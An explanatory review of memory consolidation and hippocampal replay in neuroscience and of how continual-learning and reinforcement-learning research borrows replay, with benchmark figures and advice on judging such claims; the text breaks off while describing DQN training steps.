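# Memory consolidation and replay: what machine learning has borrowed from neuroscience, and how well it works

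## How brains are thought to consolidate memories

Memory consolidation is the process that turns a new, fragile memory into a lasting one. The idea dates from 1900, when the psychologists Georg Elias Müller and Alfons Pilzecker noticed that when people learned lists of nonsense syllables, learning a second list damaged memory for the first. They concluded that some physiological process keeps strengthening new associations after learning and then tapers off, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*.

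Neuroscientists now use the word "consolidation" for two processes. Synaptic consolidation stabilises individual synapses, the connections between neurons. Systems consolidation is slower and reorganises a memory across brain regions. At first the memory depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that records single events quickly. Over time it comes to depend more on the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, where most theorists think general knowledge is stored. Replay, in which activity patterns from earlier experience recur while an animal rests or sleeps, is the leading candidate for what drives this change.

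Machine-learning researchers have often borrowed from this work, mostly because an artificial neural network that trains on something new tends to lose what it learned before. They have copied separate short-term and long-term stores, connections that strengthen when the neurons they link are active together, pairs of fast and slow learners, and replay. Neuroscientists are much surer of some of these mechanisms than of others.

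### Stores for seconds and stores for years

In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed that information passes through three stores. A sensory register very briefly holds what a person sees or hears. Whatever the person attends to enters a short-term store, which holds a few items and loses them within about half a minute unless the person rehearses them, for instance by repeating a phone number. The longer an item stays there, the more information about it reaches the long-term store, which has no known limit. Atkinson and Shiffrin treated the stores as fixed parts of the memory system and rehearsal as a "control process" that a person chooses to use.

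Word-list experiments fitted the scheme well. People remember the first and last words of a list best. If they count backwards for half a minute before recall, they lose the advantage for the last words but keep it for the first, as if the counting had emptied the short-term store.

One patient's case challenged the idea that everything must pass through the short-term store to be learned. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., who could repeat back only one or two digits yet learned word lists about as well as anyone. If the idea were right, K.F. should have learned almost nothing. Time spent in the store also mattered less than Atkinson and Shiffrin had supposed. Judging what a word means leaves a stronger memory than judging its typeface, even when both take equally long. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch replaced the short-term store with "working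 memory", a workspace with separate parts for speech sounds and for images and a controller that directs attention between them. Other psychologists divided the long-term store into memory for particular events (episodic), for facts (semantic) and for skills (procedural).

The term "short-term" still causes confusion. In the 1968 model it means seconds. Physiologists who study synapses use it more loosely, and Chen and colleagues give a range of seconds to hours. A day-old memory that still needs the hippocampus is long-term by either definition, although people who build artificial memory systems often describe the hippocampus as the brain's short-term store.

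### Hebb's rule

The multi-store model leaves open what physically changes when a memory lasts. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had offered an answer in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949): when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, some lasting change makes the first more effective at firing the second. In its simplest mathematical form, the strength *w* of the connection changes by

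Δ*w* = η · *x* · *y*

where *x* is the activity of the sending neuron, *y* that of the receiving neuron, and η a small positive number, the learning rate. The rule is entirely local. It contains no term for whether the animal did well or badly, only the activity of the two cells on either side of the synapse. Hebb's own wording is a little stricter than the formula, because a neuron that helps to fire another must fire slightly before it, so order counts as well as coincidence.

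Physiologists later found a change of this kind and named it long-term potentiation. Chen and colleagues explain that after suitable stimulation, a later stimulus of the same intensity evokes a larger response in the receiving neuron, and that the increase can persist for hours or weeks. At many synapses the trigger is the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens fully only when the sending cell releases the transmitter glutamate while the receiving cell is already active. This dependence on both cells is close to a physical version of the product *x* · *y*. A second glutamate receptor, AMPA, carries most of the ordinary signal between the cells. Researchers have blocked both receptors in sleeping people, in experiments described later.

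### What hippocampal damage showed

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to relieve the severe epilepsy of a young man, Henry Molaison, by removing much of the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue from both sides of his brain. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner published the result in 1957. Researchers called Molaison H.M. in print until his death. He could hold a conversation and repeat back a string of digits, but he forgot people within minutes of meeting them. He kept his childhood memories but lost many from the years just before the operation. In later tests he got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising.

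So the hippocampus is not the short-term store, and a person can learn at least some skills without it. The loss of recent memories but not old ones was harder to explain, because if all memories were simply kept in the hippocampus, removing it should have erased both. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes how this "temporally graded" amnesia, which doctors have since seen in other patients, led theorists to the idea of systems consolidation, in which some memories come to rely less on the hippocampus and more on the cortex over time. Careful lesion studies in animals support the idea under some conditions.

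Researchers disagree about how completely memories transfer from the hippocampus to the neocortex. In the standard model, the hippocampus stores memories temporarily and eventually is no longer needed to recall them. In Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch's rival multiple trace theory, recalling an event in detail always involves the hippocampus, whose trace acts as an index to material in the neocortex. Recalling very old memories can indeed still activate the hippocampus, as Chen and colleagues note. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues add that in humans the transfer seems to take decades, and that it is faster when the new material fits what a person already knows.

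### Why a brain would want two learners

Complementary learning systems theory (CLS) offers a reason for this arrangement. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published it in 1995, building on ideas from David Marr, and Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) revised it in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* According to the theory, the neocortex, like a many-layered artificial neural network, stores knowledge in connection weights that all its memories share, and adjusts those weights to reduce error. Sharing weights lets the network generalise to new cases, but it also means the network must learn slowly, for two reasons that Kumaran and colleagues give.

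One is statistical. Each experience is a single noisy sample of the world. Suppose a learner does nothing but track an average *m*, and after each experience *x* moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards it:

*m* ← *m* + η(*x* − *m*)

With η = 1, the estimate is the latest experience. For independent experiences, the variance of the estimate settles at η/(2 − η) times the variance of a single one, so η = 0.01 cuts it to about half a percent, but the learner then needs hundreds of experiences to get there. Small steps also help because the best value for each weight depends on all the other weights. Until experience has organised the rest of the network, the signal for changing any one weight is weak and noisy, and a large step is likely to go the wrong way.

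Even a slow learner loses old knowledge if it trains on new examples without revisiting old ones. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly demonstrated this with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly, it learned quickly but began making errors about other animals. It learned the penguin more slowly when they mixed in the old examples, but it kept the rest of its knowledge. Each update reduces the error on the current example, so if that example is always the penguin, nothing opposes a change that also makes the network classify robins as swimmers. If robins are in the mix, their errors push the shared weights back, until training settles on weights that suit both birds. Mixing old and new examples is called interleaving, and the loss of old knowledge without it is called catastrophic forgetting.

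But an animal cannot wait for hundreds of interleaved examples to learn about a lion at a watering hole. In CLS theory, the hippocampus provides this faster learning. One of its subregions, the dentate gyrus, helps give each experience a distinct pattern of active cells in another subregion, CA3, even when two experiences are much alike (pattern separation). Stronger connections among those cells then allow part of the pattern to bring back the whole (pattern completion), so seeing the watering hole brings back the memory of the lion. The hippocampus would work poorly as the only memory system, because its capacity is limited and because keeping similar experiences apart discards what they have in common.

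Replay connects the two systems. The hippocampus reactivates the new experience many times, interleaved with other memories, and the neocortex makes a small adjustment each time. Kumaran and colleagues do not specify which other memories these are. The hippocampus might draw on whatever recent experiences it still holds, or on those that resemble the new one. Or the neocortex might supply patterns consistent with its existing knowledge, in which case the interleaving would involve no faithful copies of old episodes.

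The 2016 revision made two further changes. First, replay need not match how often events happen in the real world. If it favours rare but important events, the neocortex can learn more from one encounter with a lion than from a hundred uneventful mornings. Second, the neocortex can learn quickly when new information agrees with what it already represents, because little has to be rearranged.

### The discovery of replay

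In 1995, the evidence that brains reactivate memories during sleep was one year old. It came from place cells, hippocampal neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot, so recording enough of them reveals where the animal is. In *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded large groups of these cells in three rats during spatial tasks and during slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, before and after the tasks. Cells that had fired together on the task fired together more in the sleep after it than in the sleep before. Cells that had been silent, or whose places did not overlap, showed no such increase. The comparison with earlier sleep made the result persuasive because it ruled out the possibility that these cells always fire together. The effect faded gradually over each sleep session.

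Reactivation was strongest during sharp-wave ripples, which are bursts of fast hippocampal activity, at roughly 140 to 250 cycles a second, that last around a tenth of a second and occur when an animal is asleep or sitting still. Later recordings showed that the cells also fire in order, retracing a path along a track. A typical replay lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and runs about 20 times faster than the original journey. Kumaran and colleagues think this speed is useful because it brings spikes that were seconds apart into the narrow time window in which synapses change. It also allows many repetitions in one sleep.

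David Foster and Matthew Wilson found in 2006 that replay also occurs in waking rats. Rats that paused to eat at the end of a track replayed the run they had just made, often backwards. Many place cells respond to only one direction of travel, so the reversed sequence never occurs while the animal runs, and the hippocampus cannot simply be repeating its recent input. Experimenters have since recorded replay of distant places, of shortcuts that join parts of separate journeys, and of areas the rat had seen but never entered. Replay also favours new environments and rewarded locations.

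The evidence for replay rests on a statistical procedure, the usual form of which Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe. Experimenters pick out candidate moments, typically by looking for a ripple or a surge of spikes, and divide each into slices of about ten milliseconds. They use the spikes in each slice to compute the probability that the animal is at each point on the track, then fit a straight line through the results. A good fit means that the decoded position moves along the track at a steady speed. To check that the fit isn't due to chance, they shuffle the data at least a hundred times, for example by reassigning the spikes to different cells, and count a replay only if the real fit beats nearly all the shuffled ones. Some shuffles are too lenient, and a search that starts from ripples misses any replay that occurs without them.

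### Interfering with ripples

To show that replay matters for memory, experimenters had to disrupt it. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009), Gabrielle Girardeau and her collaborators trained rats on a maze task that depends on the hippocampus. Eliminating ripples during the rest periods after training made the rats perform worse. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010), Valérie Ego-Stengel and Matthew Wilson used each rat as its own control. Every day the rats learned two identical navigation tasks, each followed by an hour of rest. After one task, electrical stimulation disrupted the activity that accompanies ripples without altering sleep-wake patterns. The rats learned the task that was not followed by stimulation significantly faster.

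Waking ripples seem to matter too, at least for some tasks. In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted these ripples while rats learned to alternate between the outer arms of a three-armed maze. This impaired the rats' performance on trips outward from the centre, when they had to remember which arm they had visited last, but not on trips back to the centre.

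Lengthening ripples has the opposite effect. In a 2019 experiment on a similar maze, researchers made rats' hippocampal cells sensitive to light and gave them a 100-millisecond pulse of light whenever a ripple began, which roughly doubled the ripple's length. Over ten days of training, these rats did better on outward trips than untreated animals and reached 80% correct in fewer sessions. Performance on trips back to the centre again did not change. Rats that received the same light at a random delay of 400 to 1,000 milliseconds after each ripple did not benefit, so extra hippocampal activity alone was evidently not enough. The longer ripples involved additional cells, many of which represented the maze arms the rat was about to enter, whereas the randomly timed pulses produced activity with little spatial content.

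Evidence from sleeping people is less direct. The review *Sleep as the Foundation of Brain Health* describes an experiment in which volunteers learned locations while smelling an odour. Exposure to the same odour during deep sleep improved their memory for the locations, but exposure during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep did not.

Some experiments have found no significant effect from disrupting ripples. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, interrupted waking ripples in rats that already knew the rules of a task and had only to remember new locations in each trial or session. In one task, five rats had to remember which four of eight maze arms they had yet to visit. They completed 68% of trials without error when ripples were disrupted, 73% when the stimulation came late, and 72% with no stimulation. In a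 second task, rats learned four baited arms over 25 trials, and the corresponding figures for the last ten trials were 74%, 80% and 73%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and a third task also showed no significant difference. Deceuninck and Kloosterman infer that waking ripples build up long-term memory over hours or days and do little for immediate choices. That would also explain the alternation results, since those rats were learning a rule across many days.

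Kovács, O'Neill and colleagues (2016) report that rats still formed a stable hippocampal map of a new environment when light pulses suppressed sharp wave ripples during the sleep after their first visit.

The disruption studies do not establish that replay causes systems consolidation, though Kumaran and colleagues cite them as evidence that it does. The rats in Girardeau's study still needed the hippocampus to perform the task, so their worse scores show that the memory was weaker, but not whether any of it had moved to the neocortex. The stimulation also abolished whole ripples, which may do more than carry replay.

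### Scaling connections down

If waking experience and replay both strengthen connections, something has to limit their total strength. Hebb's formula cannot, because with positive activities it only increases *w*, and a stronger connection makes joint firing more likely, which strengthens the connection further. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, in which learning during the day strengthens synapses overall, increasing their energy use and leaving less room for new learning, and slow-wave sleep then scales them back down.

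If a night's sleep multiplied the strength of every synapse by 0.8, the ratios between strengths would stay the same, so the pattern of what the brain knows would survive. But synapses that were barely strong enough to have an effect would fall below that level, which would remove noise but keep well-learned associations. On this account, sleep could improve memory without strengthening any synapses.

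Replay theories predict the reverse for synapses involved in recent memories, which sleep should strengthen. Chen and colleagues present both global downscaling and a rival framework of local strengthening, and suggest that the balance depends on context. The two can coexist if sleep weakens most synapses while replay protects or reinforces a few. That compromise is plausible but hard to refute, because it allows any given synapse to change in either direction.

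### What remains in dispute

Researchers long treated ripples and replay as two signs of the same event. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) detected replay without relying on ripples and analyzed 6,580 replays from 37 sessions with three rats. About 20% contained neither a ripple nor a burst of population activity, compared with the roughly 9% expected if ripples and bursts occurred independently. The replays without ripples were somewhat shorter but still averaged around 270 milliseconds. Ripples clustered where the replayed path crossed certain places in the arena, regardless of where the rat was, and those places shifted when the experimenters moved the barriers. Widloski and Foster suggest that ripples mark a subset of replays for transmission to the rest of the brain.

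Ripples can also occur without replay. Only a minority of ripples during sleep accompany any reactivation of memories, according to the abstract of *Large sharp-wave ripples promote hippocampo-cortical memory reactivation and consolidation*. An experiment that suppresses ripples therefore removes many events that contain no replay and misses some replays altogether, so its result is weaker evidence about replay than was assumed in the early papers.

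Replay also occurs outside the hippocampus. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) taught mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order, a skill that depends on the dorsolateral striatum, a region beneath the cortex. Recordings from eight mice showed that the striatum replayed the task's activity sequences during sleep, usually in the right order and at speeds from over five times slower than during the task to 20 times faster. Completely destroying the hippocampus on both sides left all features of this replay intact. When Thompson and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors in the striatum straight after an early training session, the mice's performance the next day dropped to about its level on the day before that session. The brain may therefore have several replay systems, each serving its own kind of memory, whereas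 in the standard account the hippocampus coordinates replay.

Theorists also disagree about what determines which memories are replayed. In an influential reinforcement-learning account, the brain replays the memories that would most improve future behaviour, and uses them to update its estimates of which actions lead to reward. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026) object in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* that the brain would have to know the benefit of a replay before performing it. The reinforcement-learning account also predicts that replay always favours the current goal, which recordings contradict.

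Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative that does not calculate value. While the animal is awake, their model links each item to a slowly drifting context, a blend of recent items weighted towards the latest. It does this with a Hebbian rule that learns faster for new or rewarding items. At rest, one item becomes active and brings back its context, which activates another item, usually a neighbour in the original sequence, and so on until the chain stops. With a single set of parameters, the model reproduces forward and reverse replay, the bias towards reward, and replay of paths that the animal never took. Zhou and colleagues aimed to reproduce qualitative patterns and did not fit the data quantitatively, so their results show that these effects can arise without calculating value, but not that brains produce them that way. The model also suppresses familiar items at the start of each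 replay, because the best-learned items would otherwise come up most often, grow stronger and crowd out the rest.

The review *Awake replay* (2025) finds only marginal evidence in rodents for the older idea that waking replay lets an animal consider its options before choosing a path. It favours two other functions: learning offline for later use, and marking memories for priority in the next sleep. The null results of Deceuninck and Kloosterman are consistent with this view.

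If sleep strengthens memories through Hebbian plasticity, drugs that block NMDA or AMPA receptors should cancel the benefit. In earlier work, they did not do so for declarative memory, the memory for facts and events. *Electrical Synapses Contribute to Sleep‐Dependent Declarative Memory Retention* (Feld, Niethard and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and reports a test of a different target, the electrical synapses through which some neurons pass current directly to one another. Young men took mefloquine, a malaria drug that blocks these synapses, after learning word pairs. The 20 who then slept remembered fewer pairs than they did after a placebo. The drug had no such effect on 12 men who stayed awake all night, or on 12 who took it the morning after sleeping. In rats it left ripples unchanged, so if it harms consolidation, it probably does so in some other way. Mefloquine also has effects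 other than blocking electrical synapses.

Rejecting Hebb's theory on this evidence would be premature. A dose that is safe for volunteers may leave enough NMDA receptors working. The review *Sleep smart* cites an experiment in which d-cycloserine, a drug that boosts these receptors, improved memory for word pairs over a period that included sleep. Thompson's mice also needed the receptors after training, although they were learning a skill and the receptors were in another part of the brain.

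### What is firm enough to copy

The two claims in CLS theory that engineers can rely on most are that small learning steps average out noise and that a network storing everything in shared weights needs old examples mixed in with new ones. Both follow from how such networks learn, so they would hold even if biologists had never found replay. Replay's existence, speed and bias towards new and rewarded experience are also well established. In several experiments, suppressing ripples after training slowed rats down on some spatial tasks.

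The link between these two bodies of knowledge is weaker than most machine learning researchers who borrow from them assume. No experiment described above shows that replay trains the neocortex by interleaving memories. CLS theory is a sound design either way, but it explains the brain only if this happens. The hypotheses that the brain selects memories by value, scales down synapses during sleep and uses ripples as a broadcast signal all have serious competitors. Any of them might still make a good algorithm, but the case for using one has to rest on its performance, because the neuroscience is not yet strong enough to support it.

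## Why neural networks forget, and how to test a borrowed remedy

The network that made errors about other animals while it learned about the penguin shows a general weakness of neural networks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to this weakness in 1989 with a network that learned to add. They first trained the network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, then only on the 17 that include a 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

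People also forget, but more gradually than neural networks do. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood asked volunteers to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot the first pairs abruptly.

### How new learning overwrites old

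Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, in which each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the current examples. Suppose a network has only two weights, its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5. It then trains only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 0. Since the second input is zero, only *w*₁ affects the error, and training moves it to 0. The network now outputs 0.5 for (1, 1) instead of 1.

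The network could have stored both facts, because *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1 would answer both correctly. Training on the new fact alone never reaches those weights, because the error on that fact does not depend on *w*₂. Interleaving the old example with the new one would raise *w*₂ until both answers were right.

In a network of any size, a small step with learning rate η on new data changes the error on old data by approximately

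Δ*L*(old) ≈ −η ∇*L*(old) · ∇*L*(new)

where each gradient ∇*L* lists how strongly an error responds to each weight. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, learning the new material also improves the old. If they point in opposing directions, the old error rises, and a network that trains only on new data never computes the gradient that would reveal this. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use stored examples to compute it and alter any step that would do harm.

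How much a network forgets also depends on what it had already learned. French reports that networks pretrained on random samples from a highly regular domain did not forget catastrophically when they later learned more in that domain. Large pretrained models show something similar. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two large pretrained robot-control models with three small ones trained from scratch, all with the same small replay buffer. On a 0-to-1 measure of how far success on earlier tasks fell, the pretrained models averaged 0.12 and 0.18, and the small ones 0.46 to 0.52. The models differ in size and design as well as pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, a remedy that greatly reduces forgetting in a small network may help a large pretrained one much less.

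### Three settings of very different difficulty

Researchers test remedies by splitting a dataset into parts and training on one part at a time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three versions of this test in *Three types of incremental learning*. Their simplest example splits MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, into five parts of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3.

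- In task-incremental learning, the network is told at test time which pair an image comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits.
- In domain-incremental learning, it does not know the pair, but the possible answers are the same for every pair, for instance "even" or "odd". A practical case is recognising the same objects indoors and then outdoors.
- In class-incremental learning, it must say which of the ten digits it sees, with no hint. It therefore has to tell a 1 from a 2 although it never trained on them together.

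For each setting, Van de Ven and colleagues measured a lower reference point, sequential training with no remedy, and an upper one, joint training on all the data mixed together. They also used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny colour photographs of 100 kinds of object, with the kinds split into ten groups of ten.

| Setting | MNIST, sequential | MNIST, joint | CIFAR-100, sequential | CIFAR-100, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
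| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 98.6% | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 98.2% | 7.7% | 49.8% |

The 19.9% is close to what a network would score if it labelled every image as one of the last two digits it had learned, because it would get that pair right and the other four pairs wrong.

With task labels, a designer can avoid forgetting altogether by training a separate small network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues did this with the same total number of weights and scored 99.6% on MNIST and 76.8% on CIFAR-100. Most of the continual-learning methods they tested did worse. Separate networks are therefore a fairer minimum baseline for task-incremental claims than plain sequential training.

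### Scoring a method

The usual record of an experiment is a table of accuracies, with a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. Suppose a network learns three tasks and scores as follows, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 98 | | |
| After task 2 | 60 | 97 | |
| After task 3 | 20 | 55 | 96 |

The final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (20 + 55 + 96) / 3 = 57%. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting as the best accuracy the network reached on an earlier task minus its current accuracy on that task, averaged over the earlier tasks. Accuracy has fallen by 98 − 20 = 78 points on task 1 and by 97 − 55 = 42 points on task 2, so average forgetting is 60 points.

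Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's related measure, backward transfer, is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after learning it. In this example it is −60. The two measures differ when later training first helps an old task and then harms it. If accuracy is 70 just after learning a task, rises to 80 and then falls to 50, forgetting is 30 points but backward transfer is −20.

Some researchers report the average accuracy over all stages instead of the final one. For the same network, that average is (98 + 78.5 + 57) / 3 = 77.8%, so a reader should check which average a claim uses.

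Low forgetting can also hide poor learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate small predictor for each of 20 rotated-digit tasks. After one pass through the data, these predictors had forgotten nothing but averaged only 56% accuracy, compared with 83% for a single network trained on shuffled data. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, which is a jointly trained model's accuracy on a task minus the continual learner's accuracy just after learning that task.

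The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) points out another flaw in the forgetting score. In class-incremental learning, each new task adds possible answers, so the old images become harder to classify even if the network has lost nothing. This could account for some of the 60 points in the example.

The same 57% could be a good or a poor result, depending on the scores for sequential and joint training. If sequential training scored 35% and joint training 95%, the method would have closed 22 of the 60 points between them. Joint training is a valid upper reference only if the model trains for long enough. *DLER* (2026) reports two references trained on shuffled CIFAR-100 data, one scoring 17.3% and the other 23.5%. Simple replay with 1,000 stored images scores 17.6%, so it would seem to have solved forgetting if it were compared only with the lower reference.

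### Three questions for a borrowed mechanism

Someone who proposes a brain-inspired remedy is usually making several claims at once. It helps to separate them:

1. Did the idea come from neuroscience?
2. How far does performance drop without the mechanism?
3. Does the brain-like detail beat a plain engineering version with the same memory and computation?

McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, traces elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to important weights, directly to research on synapses. He traces a rival method, learning without forgetting, to distillation, an engineering technique that trains one network to imitate another's outputs. Both methods aim to reduce forgetting, and we cannot tell from their origins which works better.

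An ablation answers the second question only if the experimenter removes one thing at a time. Suppose each training step uses 32 new examples and 32 replayed ones. Deleting the replayed half also halves the training, so the network without replay should get 64 new examples per step. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends switching buffers off, resizing them and changing how they are sampled. It also lists what experimenters should report, including the compute budget, the state of the buffer and the order of the data.

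Even a clean ablation may lead an experimenter to credit the wrong feature. If a network has a "sleep" phase in which it trains on stored examples, removing the phase removes both the sleep-like schedule and the extra training. To test the schedule, the experimenter should replace the phase with the same number of ordinary training steps on the same examples. The third question requires this kind of comparison, and two studies show how much it can affect the conclusion.

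### GDumb: what stored examples can do alone

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020), in *GDumb*, built a deliberately crude baseline. GDumb stores up to a fixed number of examples, with an equal share for each class it has seen. When the memory is full, a new example from a class below its share replaces a random example from the largest class. GDumb trains a network only when predictions are needed, each time from scratch and on the stored examples alone.

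GDumb therefore learns nothing from the examples it discards. A continual learner with the same memory has trained on the whole stream, so it ought to do better. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, it often did not. These are class-incremental accuracies for three memory sizes, in a test where methods could reuse an example only if they had stored it:

| Method | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
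|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Simple replay | 27.5% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| Replay of the examples most at risk from new learning | 29.8% | 40.0% | 47.6% |
| GDumb | 35.0% | 45.8% | 61.3% |

GDumb did not win everywhere, and its ranking depended on how the classes arrived. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 groups of classes, with 2,000 stored images and unlimited passes over each new group, it finished at 24.1%, behind two purpose-built methods, iCaRL (42.9%) and BiC (46.9%). But when the network started with 50 classes and added the rest one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4%, ahead of iCaRL (44.2%) and BiC (47.1%).

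GDumb's success also depends on how long it trains. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report in their supplement that a version with a different network and 500 stored CIFAR-10 images scored 28.4% after 8 passes over the memory, 39.9% after 64 and 47.5% after 512. With a small enough computing budget, GDumb would have scored lower than the better replay method in the table.

*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) argues that GDumb is not a valid continual-learning strategy because it must retrain from scratch for each new task. That is a good reason not to deploy it where a model must update constantly, but GDumb is still useful as a test. If a method cannot beat GDumb with the same memory, its result is no evidence that it learned anything useful from the rest of the stream. Researchers still use GDumb this way, for example in *Efficient Online Continual Learning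 in Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2025).

A later baseline also removes the memory of stored examples. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues passed raw pixels through a fixed random transformation and trained only a linear classifier on the result. The classifier beat deep networks that had learned their own features from the stream. In that setting, the networks learned features that were worse than random ones, in addition to forgetting.

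### Equal computing budgets

GDumb limits memory but not computation. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) instead let every method store all past data but limited its training computation. They argue this is closer to commercial practice. By their estimate, storing one benchmark dataset costs at most six cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100.

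Their main test began with a network pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept those 1.2 million images in memory. Another 1.2 million images, from 1,000 new classes, arrived in 20 steps. At each step a method could make 400 updates with 1,500 images each, enough to cover a quarter to a half of the stored data. A second test used landmark photographs in the order they were uploaded, with 100 updates per step.

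Methods that used more computation per update got fewer updates. Distillation, which here keeps the new network's outputs close to the old one's, runs both networks, so it got 267 updates instead of 400. Methods that examined images before choosing which to replay got 200.

The baseline drew random examples from memory, balanced by class, and trained on them in the ordinary way. No method consistently beat it. The better distillation methods came close on ImageNet, scoring 54.9% against the baseline's 55.9% when the new images arrived in random order, and 64.0% against 64.9% when they arrived class by class. On landmarks they fell well behind, at 26.4% against 35.7%. Elaborate ways of choosing examples did worse than uniform random sampling.

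More computation narrowed the gap. On the landmarks, distillation finished 11.4 points behind the baseline with 40 updates per step and 3.9 points behind with 400. It might catch up with an even larger budget, but it did not do so in these experiments.

The winning baseline is a form of replay, so the study supports the basic idea of mixing old examples with new ones but counts against the refinements researchers had added. The study also assumes that the old data are available, so it does not show what to do when privacy rules or a small device prevent storage.

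Later studies mostly support this. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, studied cases where memory is plentiful but full retraining is too expensive. Simple replay outperformed leading methods at a fraction of their GPU cost, in tests that included image classifiers and language models learning to follow instructions. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning on a Diet*, found that previously strong methods performed very poorly when both computation and labelled examples were scarce. Harun et al. (2023), in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, found that some methods even use more computation than training from scratch, which defeats one of the main reasons for continual learning.

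### Signs of a weak claim

None of the following proves that a method fails, but each leaves a simpler explanation open.

- The tests use only small images. This remains common: *DLER*, from November 2026, compares methods on CIFAR-100 and reduced versions of ImageNet.
- The network receives task labels at test time. Chaudhry and colleagues note that if each task contained one class, the label would simply be the answer.
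- There is no joint-training score, or the joint model trained too briefly.
- The paper reports forgetting without accuracy on new tasks.
- The comparison leaves out simple replay and GDumb, although the method stores examples.
- The memory budget counts stored examples and nothing else. Seo, Koh and Choi (2025), in *Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling*, point out that many methods also keep old outputs or a copy of the model. They propose counting all storage in bytes and all computation in arithmetic operations. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for such comparisons, likewise converts every kind of storage to megabytes. The amounts can be large: *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) puts 20,000 stored ImageNet images at about 3,011 megabytes, and one method's model at a further 1,833.
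- The method wins at only one buffer size. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), a system that stores no past images leads replay methods with small buffers, but one of them overtakes it in accuracy with 80 stored images. The paper's defence is that training with so large a buffer is close to ordinary training on pooled data. That may be so, but anyone who can afford to store 80 images would still do better with replay.
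- The lead is smaller than the variation between runs. With 1,000 stored CIFAR-100 images, *DLER* lists 17.6% for simple replay and 18.1% for replay of the examples most at risk, with spreads of 0.9 and 0.7 points. A difference of half a point is too small to justify the more complicated method.

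## Replaying stored experience in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions lead to the highest total over time.

A reinforcement learning agent can forget even when its task never changes, because its behaviour determines its training data. If an agent playing a video game starts to favour the left side of the screen, it soon trains mostly on experience from that side, and its estimates for the right side get worse. Experience replay counters this by storing the agent's experience and training on it again later.

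### The replay buffer, step by step

The deep Q-network, or DQN, made replay standard. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained it on 49 Atari games, giving it only the screen image and the score. On 29 of the games it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score.

DQN's network estimates a quantity *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. Training repeats four steps:

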